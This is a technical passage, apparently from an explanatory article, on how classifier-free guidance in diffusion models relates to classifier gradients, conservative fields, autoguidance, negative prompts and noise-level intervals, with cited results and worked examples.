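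Some noise levels are also more useful for classification than others. On pet photographs, classifying with a single noise level was most accurate near the middle of the range. Jeong and colleagues illustrate why with pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium denoised from various levels. At low noise, the picture stayed the same whatever the prompt was. At very high noise, the model replaced the original picture with a new one. The prompt changed the picture without erasing it only at intermediate levels. This is consistent with Backour and colleagues' finding that limiting guidance to intermediate noise levels improved FID, although classification and guidance use the predictions differently.

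### Choosing the right label and giving the right push

A classifier read out in this way compares several conditions for one fixed image. Guidance keeps the condition fixed and depends on how the ratio changes when the image changes slightly. Li and colleagues averaged 250 noise samples per class on ImageNet, which smooths out many errors, while guidance relies on a single pair of predictions at each step. The read-out also compares only conditional predictions, because the unconditional error cancels. High classification accuracy is therefore no evidence that the unconditional prediction, one of the two in the guidance term, is accurate.

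The implicit classifier has an advantage over a trained one. Ordinary classifier training fits the probabilities and can leave the gradient wrong, as with Sahu and colleagues' rippled classifiers. Diffusion training fits the scores, which are already gradients, and the classification follows from them. However, guidance uses the difference between two scores, which can be much smaller than either one. At x = 2 in the one-dimensional example, with equal shares, the scores are −1 and −1.036, so a 2% error in one of them changes the push of 0.036 by more than half.

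The size of the guidance difference is also a poor measure of how well a condition fits. Kong and colleagues proposed a second measure, which sums the squared length of this difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions over all noise levels. Averaged over real pairs of images and captions, it equals the average log-ratio. They tested it on ARO, a benchmark in which the wrong captions have the right words in the wrong order. On questions about relations between objects, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 69.1% with this measure and 50.0% with the normalised denoising error, while OpenCLIP scored 51.4%.

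For a single pair, however, the two measures can give opposite answers. For the clean sample +1 and the condition "left", which rules that sample out, the log-ratio is minus infinity. The squared difference adds up to plus infinity, because the two predictions disagree more and more as the noise falls. Choosing the condition with the largest squared difference would therefore select the wrong label. The measure's success on ARO suggests that scrambled captions change the prediction less than correct ones do, which is a weaker property than identifying the true caption.

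A diffusion model can be better than another at generating images and worse at classifying them. On the benchmarks used by Jeong and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a classification accuracy of 39%, while the earlier versions reached 43%. But when each model generated 396 images of two objects with a guidance weight of 9, 306 of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images were correct, compared with 129 of Stable Diffusion 2.0's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the newer model's conditional predictions may also be better.

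The choice of test images explains part of the gap. When each model classified pictures it had generated, the newer model was the most accurate of the three, but its accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points, depending on the task, on pictures made by the other versions. During sampling, the implicit classifier only receives the generator's own partly denoised images, so accuracy on those is more relevant to guidance than accuracy on photographs. However, even the test on self-generated pictures only measures which caption scores highest for a finished picture, and none of these studies compared the guidance term with a known correct gradient.

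## Is the classifier-free guidance term the gradient of any objective?

With exact scores, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is the gradient of the ideal implicit classifier's log-probability. But a trained network outputs one number per pixel value, and nothing in its architecture forces those numbers to form the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans conceded that the difference between two such predictions is in general not the gradient of any classifier. There may be no *scalar function* (one that gives each image a single number) whose gradient equals that difference.

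They presented this as a further reason why a guided step is not an adversarial attack on a classifier. But the argument only rules out an exact match. If the guidance term were very close to some classifier's gradient, following either would have nearly the same effect, so the size of the difference matters.

### Conservative fields

A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in space. It is *conservative* if it is the gradient of a scalar function, called its potential. There are two ways to test whether a field is conservative.

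The first is path independence. Suppose a walk from one point to another is split into small steps, and each step's length is multiplied by the field's component in that direction. For a conservative field, these products add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, whichever route the walk takes. The total is therefore zero for a walk that returns to its starting point.

The second test checks whether the field's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, is symmetric. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i changes with coordinate j. If the field is the gradient of a potential φ, that entry is the second derivative of φ with respect to coordinates i and j. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the matrix is symmetric. Conversely, a smooth field whose Jacobian is symmetric everywhere in the space is conservative.

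In one dimension the Jacobian is a single number and always symmetric, so the one-dimensional examples so far could not have shown this problem. Two dimensions are enough. Take the field

F(x, y) = (−ky, kx)

The field's arrows circle the origin, and their length is k times the distance from it. The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −k and k, so the matrix is symmetric only if k = 0. On the unit circle, the field points along the circle with strength k, so its line integral over one lap of length 2π is 2πk.

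If this field were the gradient of a condition's log-probability, one counterclockwise lap of the unit circle with k = 0.1 would raise the log-probability by 0.63, making the condition 1.9 times as probable at the same point. Moving from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) over the top of the circle would raise it by 0.31, and moving underneath would lower it by 0.31. A scalar function has only one difference between two points, so this field is not the gradient of any scalar function.

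### How far do trained networks depart from a gradient?

*On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives an early measurement of how far score networks are from being gradients. It averages ‖J − Jᵀ‖² / (4‖J‖²) over the data, where J is the network's Jacobian, Jᵀ is its transpose and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 for a gradient and 1 for a pure rotation like F. For ordinary score networks trained on two-dimensional data, it was about 0.001 on eight separate clusters and 0.08 on a spiral.

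In *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025) measured ‖J − Jᵀ‖², where J is the network's Jacobian, for a network trained on 64 × 64-pixel animal faces. They found the network approximately conservative except close to t = 0, where the measure rose. Part of that rise may be due to the size of the Jacobian, which the measure doesn't divide by, since scores change very steeply when almost no noise is left.

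No one appears to have published the same measurement for the guidance difference, and we can't infer it from the figures for single scores. When one network makes both the conditional and unconditional predictions, they could plausibly contain the same rotation, which would cancel when we subtract one from the other. But the guidance difference can be much smaller than a score, so a rotation that is negligible relative to the score may still be large relative to the difference.

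*Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring the asymmetry. It studied flow models, relatives of diffusion models whose networks predict a velocity, and estimated the divergence of the guidance difference, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of its Jacobian. This divergence was small compared with that of the main velocity for most of the sampling run and rose sharply near the end. It doesn't show whether the Jacobian is asymmetric, since the rotation F has zero divergence for every k. But the paper estimated it by multiplying the Jacobian by random vectors, and the same technique can estimate ‖J − Jᵀ‖², so the missing measurement is feasible.

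### Does forcing a gradient help?

A network is conservative by construction if it outputs a single number, the *energy*, and the sampler uses the energy's negative gradient as the score. Computing the gradient requires an extra backward pass through the network. According to Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, Salimans and Ho tried such a network in 2021 and found image quality similar to that of an ordinary network.

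Chao and colleagues compared the two designs on two-dimensional data, using the same number of parameters. The ordinary network fitted the scores slightly better, with an error of 0.414 against 0.434 on the eight clusters. Its samples had higher precision on the clusters (0.945 against 0.911) and lower precision on the spirals (0.591 against 0.622), though the uncertainty ranges for the spirals overlap. Chao and colleagues proposed a compromise, an ordinary network trained with a penalty on asymmetry. It reached a precision of 0.956 on the clusters, and they report that the penalty also improved an existing image generator on four image collections.

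Thornton and colleagues instead started from a trained score network. They trained an energy network to minimize the mean squared error between its gradient and the score network's output. This *conservative projection* keeps the part of the score that is the gradient of a scalar function and discards the rotational part. The table gives FIDs for generation without labels.

| Image collection | Ordinary network | Energy network trained from scratch | Energy network trained by projection |
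|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.21 | 6.17 | 3.01 |
| CelebA | 1.89 | 2.87 | 2.60 |
| AFHQv2 | 2.35 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| FFHQ | 2.61 | 2.71 | 2.64 |

Projection outperformed training from scratch on all four datasets, but the ordinary network did better than both. Energy networks are harder to train, so this gap doesn't show that rotation improves images. Thornton and colleagues attribute the instability to a noisy training loss and to the gradient operation, which lacks the normalization and shortcut connections that stabilize modern networks.

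A scalar energy makes it possible to compare samples. Thornton and colleagues generated faces in batches and, during denoising, copied the samples with low energy and dropped those with high energy. The match between image and description, measured with CLIP, rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for "Blonde woman, lipstick" and also improved for the other four descriptions they tried.

### Cyclic preferences and EnergyFlow

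The case for making the learned field the gradient of a scalar is stronger when someone wants to use the field as a reward. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) study robots that learn from demonstrations, with a diffusion model generating the robot's next action. They argue that a non-conservative score field implies *cyclic preferences*, in which action A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

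They support this with a citation, not a proof, but the rotation F gives an example. If three actions are equally spaced around the unit circle, and the preference between two actions is defined as the line integral of F along the straight line joining them, then each anticlockwise step gains 0.87k, including the step from the third action back to the first, so the preferences form a cycle. The cycle appears only when preferences are defined this way. A sampler follows the field from one starting point and never compares finished actions, so it can work with a field that would be useless as a reward.

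Ji and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called EnergyFlow, which trains a scalar energy and generates actions from its gradient. Their main theorem connects that energy to a reward. It assumes that the expert who gave the demonstrations chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

Here Q is the value of the action including later rewards, α is a temperature that sets how random the expert is, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to a. The term log Z(s) does not depend on a and drops out, which leaves

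∇_a Q(s, a) = α · ∇_a log π(a | s)

The score of the expert's actions is therefore the gradient of their value, up to the factor α. An energy that matches the score ranks actions correctly within a state, but it can't be used to compare actions across states because it has a separate unknown constant for each state.

The proof is short, and the result depends mostly on the assumption. Any positive density fits the formula if we define Q as α times its logarithm. The theorem equates an action's value with how often the expert chooses it, so a habit would count as a preference. This difficulty appeared in one of the paper's own experiments, where progress stalled early when Ji and colleagues used the raw energy as the reward for training a new robot policy. They explain that maximizing likelihood under the demonstrations can encourage a robot to stay in common states. Subtracting the average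 energy of 16 random actions in each state removed the problem on two simulated tasks, and success came close to that with a detailed hand-designed reward.

They also show that if the learned score is wrong by at most η at every point, the energy difference between two actions is wrong by at most η times the distance between them. The bound comes from adding up the error along the straight line between the actions, which path independence allows. It requires a limit on the largest error, but training reduces only the average squared error.

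EnergyFlow also performed well as a robot policy. On five simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, it succeeded 93.8% of the time on average, compared with 91.2% for Diffusion Policy, the best ordinary diffusion method tested. The largest gap was on the hardest task, hanging a tool, where EnergyFlow succeeded 84.2% of the time and Diffusion Policy 77.2%. On five Meta-World tasks, the averages were 92.5% and 90.7%. A physical robot trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded in every trial of two tasks, moving a bottle into a box and opening a drawer. In these experiments, requiring the model's output to be a gradient did not reduce performance, although it had in the image models.

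EnergyFlow's scalar describes only a conditional distribution, but a guidance term also needs an unconditional one. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition*, built a planner for a small-scale car in which both the conditional and the unconditional predictions are gradients of energies. The guidance term is the gradient of the difference between them, the unconditional energy minus the conditional energy. The planner failed in only 0.57% of simulated cases, but a separate filter chose the safest path from each batch, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of using energies.

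### Is the rotation harmless?

Horvat and Pfister reply that correct sampling doesn't require a conservative field. They ask which errors r can be added to the true score without changing the distribution of the samples at any noise level. Under the probability-flow ODE, the condition is

∇ · r + r · ∇ log p_t = 0

The first term is the divergence of r, and the second measures whether r carries samples towards denser or sparser regions. Suppose the noisy data follow a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on the origin, with variance 1 in every direction. The true score is (−x, −y). The rotation F has zero divergence and is perpendicular to this score everywhere, so it meets the condition for every k. Each sample circles the origin as the noise falls, but the distribution as a whole looks the same. Horvat and Pfister call this *gauge freedom*, a term from physics.

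They prove that any field with a finite mean square splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder that meets the condition. Sampling is exact if and only if the gradient part equals the true score. Being conservative is therefore not sufficient for exact sampling either, because a network that always returned zero would be the gradient of a constant but would generate no data. The same split justifies the conservative projection, which discards only the remainder.

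Horvat and Pfister make an exception for reading local information from the field itself, where they advise using a conservative network. They placed two-dimensional data in a five-dimensional space and tried to recover the data's dimension, 2, from trained networks. The conservative network gave the right answer, but the ordinary one did not. Inferring an objective from a guidance term also involves reading information from the field, so their advice is relevant to it.

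The reply can also fail when the aim is only to sample, because the condition contains the density p_t and guidance moves the samples to a different density. Luo, Yao and Li (2026) show in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* that rotations which are harmless without guidance can then change the result. For example, if guidance shifts the centre of the round cloud to (2, 0), the rotation F still circles the origin, so it now pushes the cloud by (0, 2k) on average.

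Guidance also enlarges the errors. The error in the guided score is γ times the conditional error plus (1 − γ) times the unconditional error. At γ = 4, two unrelated errors of equal size combine into an error five times as large. For a class of mixtures of normal distributions sampled with the ODE, Luo and colleagues prove that, as γ grows, the rotations eventually account for most of the KL divergence between guidance with learned scores and guidance with exact ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the rotation from each score appeared to keep objects more intact under strong guidance, but they judged this only by looking at the images.

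Horvat and Pfister's result therefore covers sampling at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the samples follow the density that the condition refers to, but not at the larger weights that most image generators use.

### What "approximately an objective" can mean

The split into a gradient and a remainder suggests defining the approximate objective, for one noise level and a stated distribution of samples, as the scalar function whose gradient is closest on average to the guidance term. The approximation is better when the remainder is smaller.

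Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, define the *relative reward* of two diffusion models as the scalar function whose gradient is closest to the difference between the models' outputs, because that difference may not itself be a gradient. They trained a network to find this function. When they compared a model that moves through a maze at random with one that heads for a goal, the learned reward was highest for paths that reached the goal. When they compared Stable Diffusion with a version designed to avoid harmful content, the reward was lower for harmful images. The difference between two imperfect models can therefore contain a useful objective.

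The scalar whose gradient is closest to the field depends on where the samples are. For the rotation F and a cloud centred on the origin, this scalar is a constant, which favours no point over another. If the cloud is centred on (2, 0) instead, the scalar is 2ky, which favours points higher up, and its gradient accounts for two thirds of the field's mean square. Raising γ changes where the samples go, so the approximate objective can change even though the network and the condition stay the same.

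Any such objective also depends on the noise level, even with exact scores. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (Peng and Ma, 2026) shows that in that case the guided velocity is the gradient of a potential at each moment of sampling, provided that γ is constant or depends only on time. The potential changes during sampling, so the total push along a path is not the difference between two values of one fixed function. If γ also depends on the sample, the guided velocity may not be a gradient. For example, (1, 0) is the gradient of x, but multiplying it by y gives (y, 0), which is not a gradient because its Jacobian is not symmetric. Peng and Ma's method caps the guidance separately for each sample, so its guided velocity is generally not the gradient of a potential.

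## What happens when the unconditional score is replaced?

A trained generator makes errors in both of the predictions that classifier-free guidance subtracts. Write e_c for the error in the conditional score and e_∅ for the error in the unconditional score. The guidance term is then

∇ log p_t(c | x_t) + e_c − e_∅

If both predictions were perfect, only the gradient of the ideal implicit classifier would remain. When they are imperfect, their errors can be useful. Suppose the unconditional error e_∅ points the same way as the conditional error e_c and is twice as long. Then e_c − e_∅ equals −e_c, and guidance at γ = 2 exactly cancels the error in the conditional prediction. An unconditional prediction with the right kind of error would therefore improve images for a reason that has little to do with the condition. To see how much of guidance works this way, researchers have replaced the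 unconditional prediction with other references.

### A worse copy of the same model

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, replaced the unconditional prediction with that of a smaller, less trained version of the generator. Both versions receive the same condition c. They call the method *autoguidance*:

guided score = s_poor(x_t, c) + γ · [s_good(x_t, c) − s_poor(x_t, c)]

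Both models are trained to approximate the same density, p_t(x_t | c), so the classifier's gradient cancels. This leaves only the difference between their errors, which would be zero if both models were perfect.

The training loss gives a reason to expect a benefit. Karras and colleagues argue that it behaves much like maximum likelihood, which heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to any training image. A network with limited capacity therefore spreads its probability too widely, and samples from the outer parts of its distribution are strange or broken images. A weaker network spreads its probability even more widely.

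A one-dimensional example shows the correction. Suppose that at some noise level the true density for the condition is N(0, 1), the good model has learned N(0, 1.2) and the poor one N(0, 2). Their scores are −x/1.2 and −x/2, so the difference, −x/3, points toward zero. At γ = 1.5 the guided score is −x, which matches the true score. At γ = 3 it is −1.5x, the score of a density with variance 0.67, which is too narrow.

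If the poor model is instead off-centre, with distribution N(1, 1.2), the difference between the two scores is a constant −0.83. Guidance at γ = 1.5 then moves the centre to −0.5 and leaves the variance at 1.2, which is worse than no guidance.

#### The tree example

Karras and colleagues tested the idea on two-dimensional data with two classes, each shaped like a thin, branching tree. They built each tree from 1,016 normal distributions, which let them calculate the exact scores. The main network had 64 features per layer and was trained for 4,096 iterations, while the guiding network had 32 features per layer and was trained for 512.

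Without guidance, many samples fell outside the tree. Classifier-free guidance at γ = 4 removed these outliers, but it also emptied the region near the other class and dropped whole branches. Lengthening every score vector by a factor of 1.4 crowded the samples together and left the outer branches empty. Dhariwal and Nichol had similarly got smooth, blurry photographs when they scaled the whole score. Autoguidance at γ = 3 pulled the samples onto the tree and kept all the branches.

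Classifier-free guidance therefore pushed samples away from the other class and also moved them inward towards the core of their own branches. A classifier's gradient should have the first effect, but it doesn't explain the second. Karras and colleagues attribute the inward pull to the unconditional network, which has to model all classes with a small share of the training and so learns a more spread-out density.

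#### The errors have to match

To test whether the two models must fail in the same way, they took EDM2-S, a class-conditional ImageNet generator with an FID of 2.56, and deliberately damaged it. One kind of damage was *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values. The other was extra noise in the input image. They damaged the main model mildly and the guiding model twice as much.

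| Damage | Main model FID | Guiding model FID | Best guided FID | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 5% and 10% | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| Input noise, 10% and 20% | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2 |
| Dropout in one, input noise in the other | 4.98 or 3.96 | 9.73 or 15.00 | no improvement | 1 |

When the guiding model and the main model had matching damage, guidance brought the FID back to that of the undamaged model. It didn't help at any weight when the damage was mismatched. As the off-centre example suggests, it isn't enough for the guiding model to be bad.

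Only some degraded models work as guides. Adding dropout or extra input noise to a copy of a normal generator did not produce a useful guide, since a normal generator doesn't suffer from those problems. Training the guide on less data didn't help either. Using a smaller network and training it for less time did work, and every generator is limited in size and training time to some extent.

#### Results on ImageNet

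The table gives the best FIDs of Karras and colleagues. *Interval guidance* is classifier-free guidance at a middle range of noise levels only.

| Generator | Image size | No guidance | Classifier-free | Interval | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 512 × 512 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL | 512 × 512 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S | 64 × 64 | 1.58 | 1.48 | – | 1.01 |
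| EDM2-S without labels | 512 × 512 | 11.67 | – | – | 3.86 |

For EDM2-S at the larger image size, the guide was the next smaller network, EDM2-XS, with one sixteenth of the training. Training it added only 3.6% to the training compute. Shortening the guide's training mattered more than reducing its size. A guide as large as the main model but trained for less time gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller but fully trained guide gave 2.13.

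These results are the best of three evaluations after a search over five settings, so they make the method look slightly better than it is. One of the settings is how strongly to average each network's weights over training. When both networks had to use the same averaging, the FID was 1.53, still better than interval guidance.

The result for the generator without labels matters most for interpreting guidance. This generator has no condition, so no classifier gradient could help it, yet its FID fell by two thirds.

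#### Does autoguidance favour the class?

FID doesn't show whether an image matches its label. In *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured this by having a classifier trained on real photographs label 50,000 generated images. They also measured FD-DINOv2, a distance computed like FID but with features from the image encoder DINOv2.

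| Generator | Guidance | FD-DINOv2 (lower is better) | Images in the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | none | 68.29 | 90.0% |
| EDM2-S | classifier-free | 51.80 | 94.9% |
| EDM2-S | autoguidance | 38.50 | 90.6% |
| EDM2-XXL | none | 42.58 | 90.8% |
| EDM2-XXL | classifier-free | 32.74 | 93.7% |
| EDM2-XXL | autoguidance | 24.83 | 90.2% |

On both generators, autoguidance improved the distance more than classifier-free guidance did but left the accuracy almost unchanged. Classifier-free guidance raised the accuracy by three to five percentage points. So the part of the term that depends on the condition makes the class of an image easier to recognise, but most of the gain in realism does not depend on that part.

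Karras and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance and autoguidance to DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that comes in several sizes. In the examples they selected, both methods improved quality, but classifier-free guidance simplified the style and layout towards a standard depiction of the prompt, while autoguidance kept more of the original composition. Few large generators come with the early, smaller snapshots that autoguidance needs.

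### Wrong labels, unwanted prompts and a false noise level

#### A random label

Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024), in *No Training, No Problem*, kept one fully trained network and replaced the blank condition with one drawn at random, such as a class label. They call this *independent condition guidance*. It gave an FID of 5.50 on the ImageNet generator DiT-XL/2, compared with 5.56 for ordinary classifier-free guidance, and 20.05 compared with 20.13 on Stable Diffusion. The two methods also produced almost identical images. Pure Gaussian noise worked as well as a random label. Because the method needs no blank condition, it makes condition dropout unnecessary, and a DiT trained without dropout reached an FID about 20% lower for the same number of iterations.

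The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. If a label ŷ is independent of the sample, p(ŷ | x_t) is the same for every x_t, so its gradient is zero and the score given ŷ equals the unconditional score. But the network was trained on labels that matched their images, so when it receives "goldfish", it returns the score for goldfish regardless of how the label was chosen.

In the one-dimensional example at x = 2, the score is −1 for "right" and −3 for "left", so the score for a random label averages −2, while the unconditional score is −1.036. Subtracting the random-label score from the score for "right" gives an average push towards "right" of 1, instead of 0.036 with the unconditional score. This average push doesn't fade as it becomes clearer that the sample belongs to the class.

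At x = 0 the average over random labels is 0, which is correct. More generally, a very noisy sample fits all classes about equally well, so the unconditional score is close to the plain average of the class scores. At very low noise the condition hardly changes the network's prediction, as Jeong and colleagues' pictures showed. Random labels can therefore stand in well for the unconditional score at both ends of the noise range, which may explain the close match in FID better than the derivation does. Sadat and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatched label gives the network an input unlike those in training, but report that this caused no trouble in practice.

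#### A false noise level

They also tried *time-step guidance*, which keeps the condition unchanged and compares the network's prediction for the correct noise level with its prediction for a slightly wrong one. Given the wrong level, the network removes too much or too little noise. On DiT-XL/2, this lowered FID from 15.49 to 6.39 with class labels and from 48.67 to 29.03 without them.

Diversity also fell. With labels, recall dropped from 0.74 to 0.65, and a larger guidance weight lowered it further. A loss of diversity under guidance therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is involved.

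#### A negative prompt

Users of text-to-image models often type a *negative prompt* that lists what they don't want, such as "blurry". According to *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023), which carries guidance over to language models, the negative prompt simply takes the place of the blank condition. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes the result as

ε̂_guided = ε̂₊ + φ · (ε̂₊ − ε̂₋)

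where ε̂₊ and ε̂₋ are the predictions for the wanted and the unwanted prompt, and φ is γ − 1.

With exact scores, the difference is the gradient of log [p(c₊ | x_t) / p(c₋ | x_t)], so guidance raises the log-odds of one prompt against the other, not the probability of the wanted prompt. In the one-dimensional example, with "right" as the wanted condition and "left" as the unwanted one, the push is (1 − x) − (−1 − x) = 2 at every x. A sample at x = 2, almost certainly already on the right, gets the same push as one at x = −2. Because odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, guidance against a negative prompt has no natural stopping point. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Handke and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier theoretical work in which the best weight for this kind of guidance depends on the current sample.

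The reference can also change at each sampling step. The main method of Shenoy and colleagues runs an ordinary image classifier on the expected clean sample. If the intended class has too low a probability, the most probable wrong class becomes the reference, so a half-formed husky that resembles a wolf moves away from "wolf". With this method, 95.4% of EDM2-S images matched their label, and FD-DINOv2 was 40.71. The reference network was also smaller and less trained than the main one, so the difference between their predictions reflected both the change of class and the weaker network.

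*MCLR* (2026) describes such variants in one framework. Each uses a positive distribution p⁺ and a negative distribution p⁻, and guidance raises the ratio p⁺/p⁻ at the sample. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the class, corresponds to the case where p⁺ is the data with condition c and p⁻ is all the data. In autoguidance, the corresponding classifier would predict which of two generators made the image.

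### Splitting the term into a shift and a contrast

Replacing the unconditional score shows what it contributes. Another approach keeps it and decomposes the guidance term. *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* (Li, Wang and Qu, 2025) does this for a *linear* diffusion model, which treats the images of a class as one normal distribution and all images together as another, each with its own mean and covariance.

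Consider one direction in the space of images. If the data have variance λ along it and the noise has variance σ², the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction k = λ/(λ + σ²) of the sample's distance from the mean. Let k_c and μ_c be the fraction and mean for the class, and k_∅ and μ_∅ those for all the data. Along that direction, the guidance term is

[(k_c − k_∅) · (x − μ_c) + (1 − k_∅) · (μ_c − μ_∅)] / σ²

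The second part, the *mean shift*, doesn't contain x, so it gives every sample the same push from the average image towards the average image of the class. The first part depends on the sample. It amplifies the sample's distance from the class mean where the class varies more than the data as a whole (k_c > k_∅), and shrinks that distance where the class varies less.

In this example, σ² = 1, the class mean is one unit above the overall mean, and the sample is two units above the class mean. The table shows the push in two directions.

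| Class variance | Overall variance | Sample-dependent part | Mean shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

For real images, the directions come from comparing the two covariance matrices. Li, Wang and Qu call them positive and negative *contrastive principal components*. On the ImageNet class "tench", a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, the positive components captured the pattern of a person holding a fish. The negative ones were harder to interpret, but suppressing them reduced background clutter.

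They then looked for the same effects in EDM, a real nonlinear generator. They made 1,000 images of a class with guidance and 1,000 without, and projected both sets onto each kind of direction. As the formula predicts, guidance moved the samples further along the positive components and the mean shift, and reduced the negative components.

At high noise, the mean shift alone reproduced most of what full guidance did to EDM's images. Because the shift is the same for every sample, it also reduced the images' variety, and it improved FD-DINOv2 only up to a moderate weight. At low noise, the linear formula no longer matched full guidance, which mainly refined local detail and left the layout unchanged.

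This analysis assumes that both denoisers are the best possible linear ones, so it can explain how guidance makes classes more distinct without relying on a training gap between the conditional and unconditional models. Autoguidance isolates the opposite case, in which both models receive the same condition and differ only by the training gap.

### At which noise levels does guidance help?

In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed interval guidance, which applies classifier-free guidance only at middle noise levels and so allows a larger weight there. In the comparison by Karras and colleagues, the best weight rose from 1.4 to 2.1 for EDM2-S and from 1.2 to 2 for EDM2-XXL. For EDM2-XXL, interval guidance improved FID by more than four times as much as guidance at all noise levels did.

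Koulischer and colleagues explain why it is better not to guide at either end of the noise range. At high noise, guidance commits all samples to the same coarse, condition-dependent layout, which is consistent with the mean shift dominating. At low noise, the conditional and unconditional predictions nearly agree and either can restore the fine detail, so guidance is largely unnecessary. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the early steps but finds that strong guidance in the late steps is harmful because it suppresses fine variation.

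The best guidance interval depends on the conditional model and the metric. According to Koulischer and colleagues, guidance can start later when the conditional model is better, and the interval with the best FD-DINOv2 is wider and starts earlier than the one with the best FID.

Unlike classifier-free guidance, autoguidance lost some of its benefit when Karras and colleagues limited it to an interval of noise levels, which suggests that it helps at all of them. They explain that at high noise the conditional and unconditional models approximate very different distributions, so the difference between their outputs contains a lot of content, while a good and a poor model of the same class approximate the same distribution. If so, the harm that classifier-free guidance does at high noise would come from the condition part of its guidance term, not from the correction of errors.

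#### A weight that depends on the sample

*Feedback Guidance* starts from a third possibility, a weak conditional prediction. The generator sees each class or prompt rarely, so its conditional density may still contain some of the unconditional one:

learned p(x_t | c) = (1 − π) · p(x_t) + π · true p(x_t | c)

Here π is the share that the generator has learned correctly. Solving for the true density and taking the score gives the usual guidance formula, but with the weight

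r / (r − (1 − π))

where r is the learned p(x_t | c) divided by p(x_t). In the one-dimensional example with π = 0.5, the weight is 1.5 at x = 2, 2 at x = 0 and about 29 at x = −2. A sample that already fits the condition gets little extra guidance, and one on the wrong side gets a lot. If the assumption holds, these weights recover the correct conditional score at every point.

Since r is unknown, the sampler estimates it from how well the two predictions have accounted for the steps taken so far, and caps the weight. Koulischer and colleagues report that the method clearly outperforms classifier-free guidance on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels and is competitive with interval guidance. It also gave complex prompts larger weights than simple ones. *C^2FG* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses upper bounds on the gap between the conditional and unconditional scores to reach a related conclusion,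 that a fixed weight cannot suit every step because the gap changes over the sampling run.

### Which effects would a classifier's gradient produce?

The gradient of an exact classifier would make samples easier to recognise, move them away from the boundary with other classes and reduce their variety somewhat. Classifier-free guidance has all three effects. The higher label accuracy in Shenoy and colleagues' test, the missing branches in the tree example and Zhao and Schwing's bent sampling paths all fit the classifier interpretation.

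A classifier's gradient would be zero for a generator without a condition, for two models with the same condition and for a false noise level, yet guidance improved FID considerably in all of these cases. A classifier's gradient would also fade once the class was certain, but the push from a random label or a negative prompt does not, at least in the exact one-dimensional case. The linear analysis is also inconsistent with a classifier. Where the class varies more than the data as a whole, the ratio of the two normal densities grows without limit, which would eventually imply a class probability above 1.

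Better image quality alone isn't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier gradient also improved the FID of a class-conditional generator, without using a weaker generator, possibly because a generator is best at making images typical of their class, so a push towards the class avoids some of its failures. The gradient also lowered recall. Shenoy and colleagues measured recall with a classifier trained on the generated images, and found that autoguidance raised it from 71.5% to 74.1%, while classifier-free guidance lowered it to 70.0%.

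The errors may also explain why guidance at the same γ had a weaker effect on Ho and Salimans's models trained with more condition dropout. More dropout trains the unconditional prediction more and the conditional one less, so the gap between their errors should shrink. An exact classifier's gradient would not depend on the dropout probability.

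## Which distribution does a guided sampler draw from?

If the conditional and unconditional scores were exact, guidance would have no errors to correct. At γ = 1 the sampler would draw from the conditional distribution. For larger weights, the usual answer is the *tilted distribution*:

p(x) · p(c | x)^γ

The tilted density p(x) · p(c | x)^γ is proportional, by Bayes' rule, to p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ). The tilt favours images that clearly match the condition. At γ = 3, an image with a class probability of 90% keeps 73% of its original density p(x), and one with 50% keeps 12.5%, before rescaling. Ho and Salimans compared the effect of classifier guidance to low-temperature sampling, which raises a density to a power above 1 and so makes typical samples more common.

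A guided sampler isn't generally guaranteed to draw from the tilted distribution, even though its score is correct for that distribution at t = 0. At noise level t, the guided score is the gradient of log [p_t(x) · p_t(c | x)^γ], and at t = 0 the density in brackets is the tilted distribution. But the reverse SDE and the probability-flow ODE are only guaranteed to work if the scores at all noise levels belong to one distribution with different amounts of noise added, and the guided scores generally don't.

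### Tilting before or after the noise

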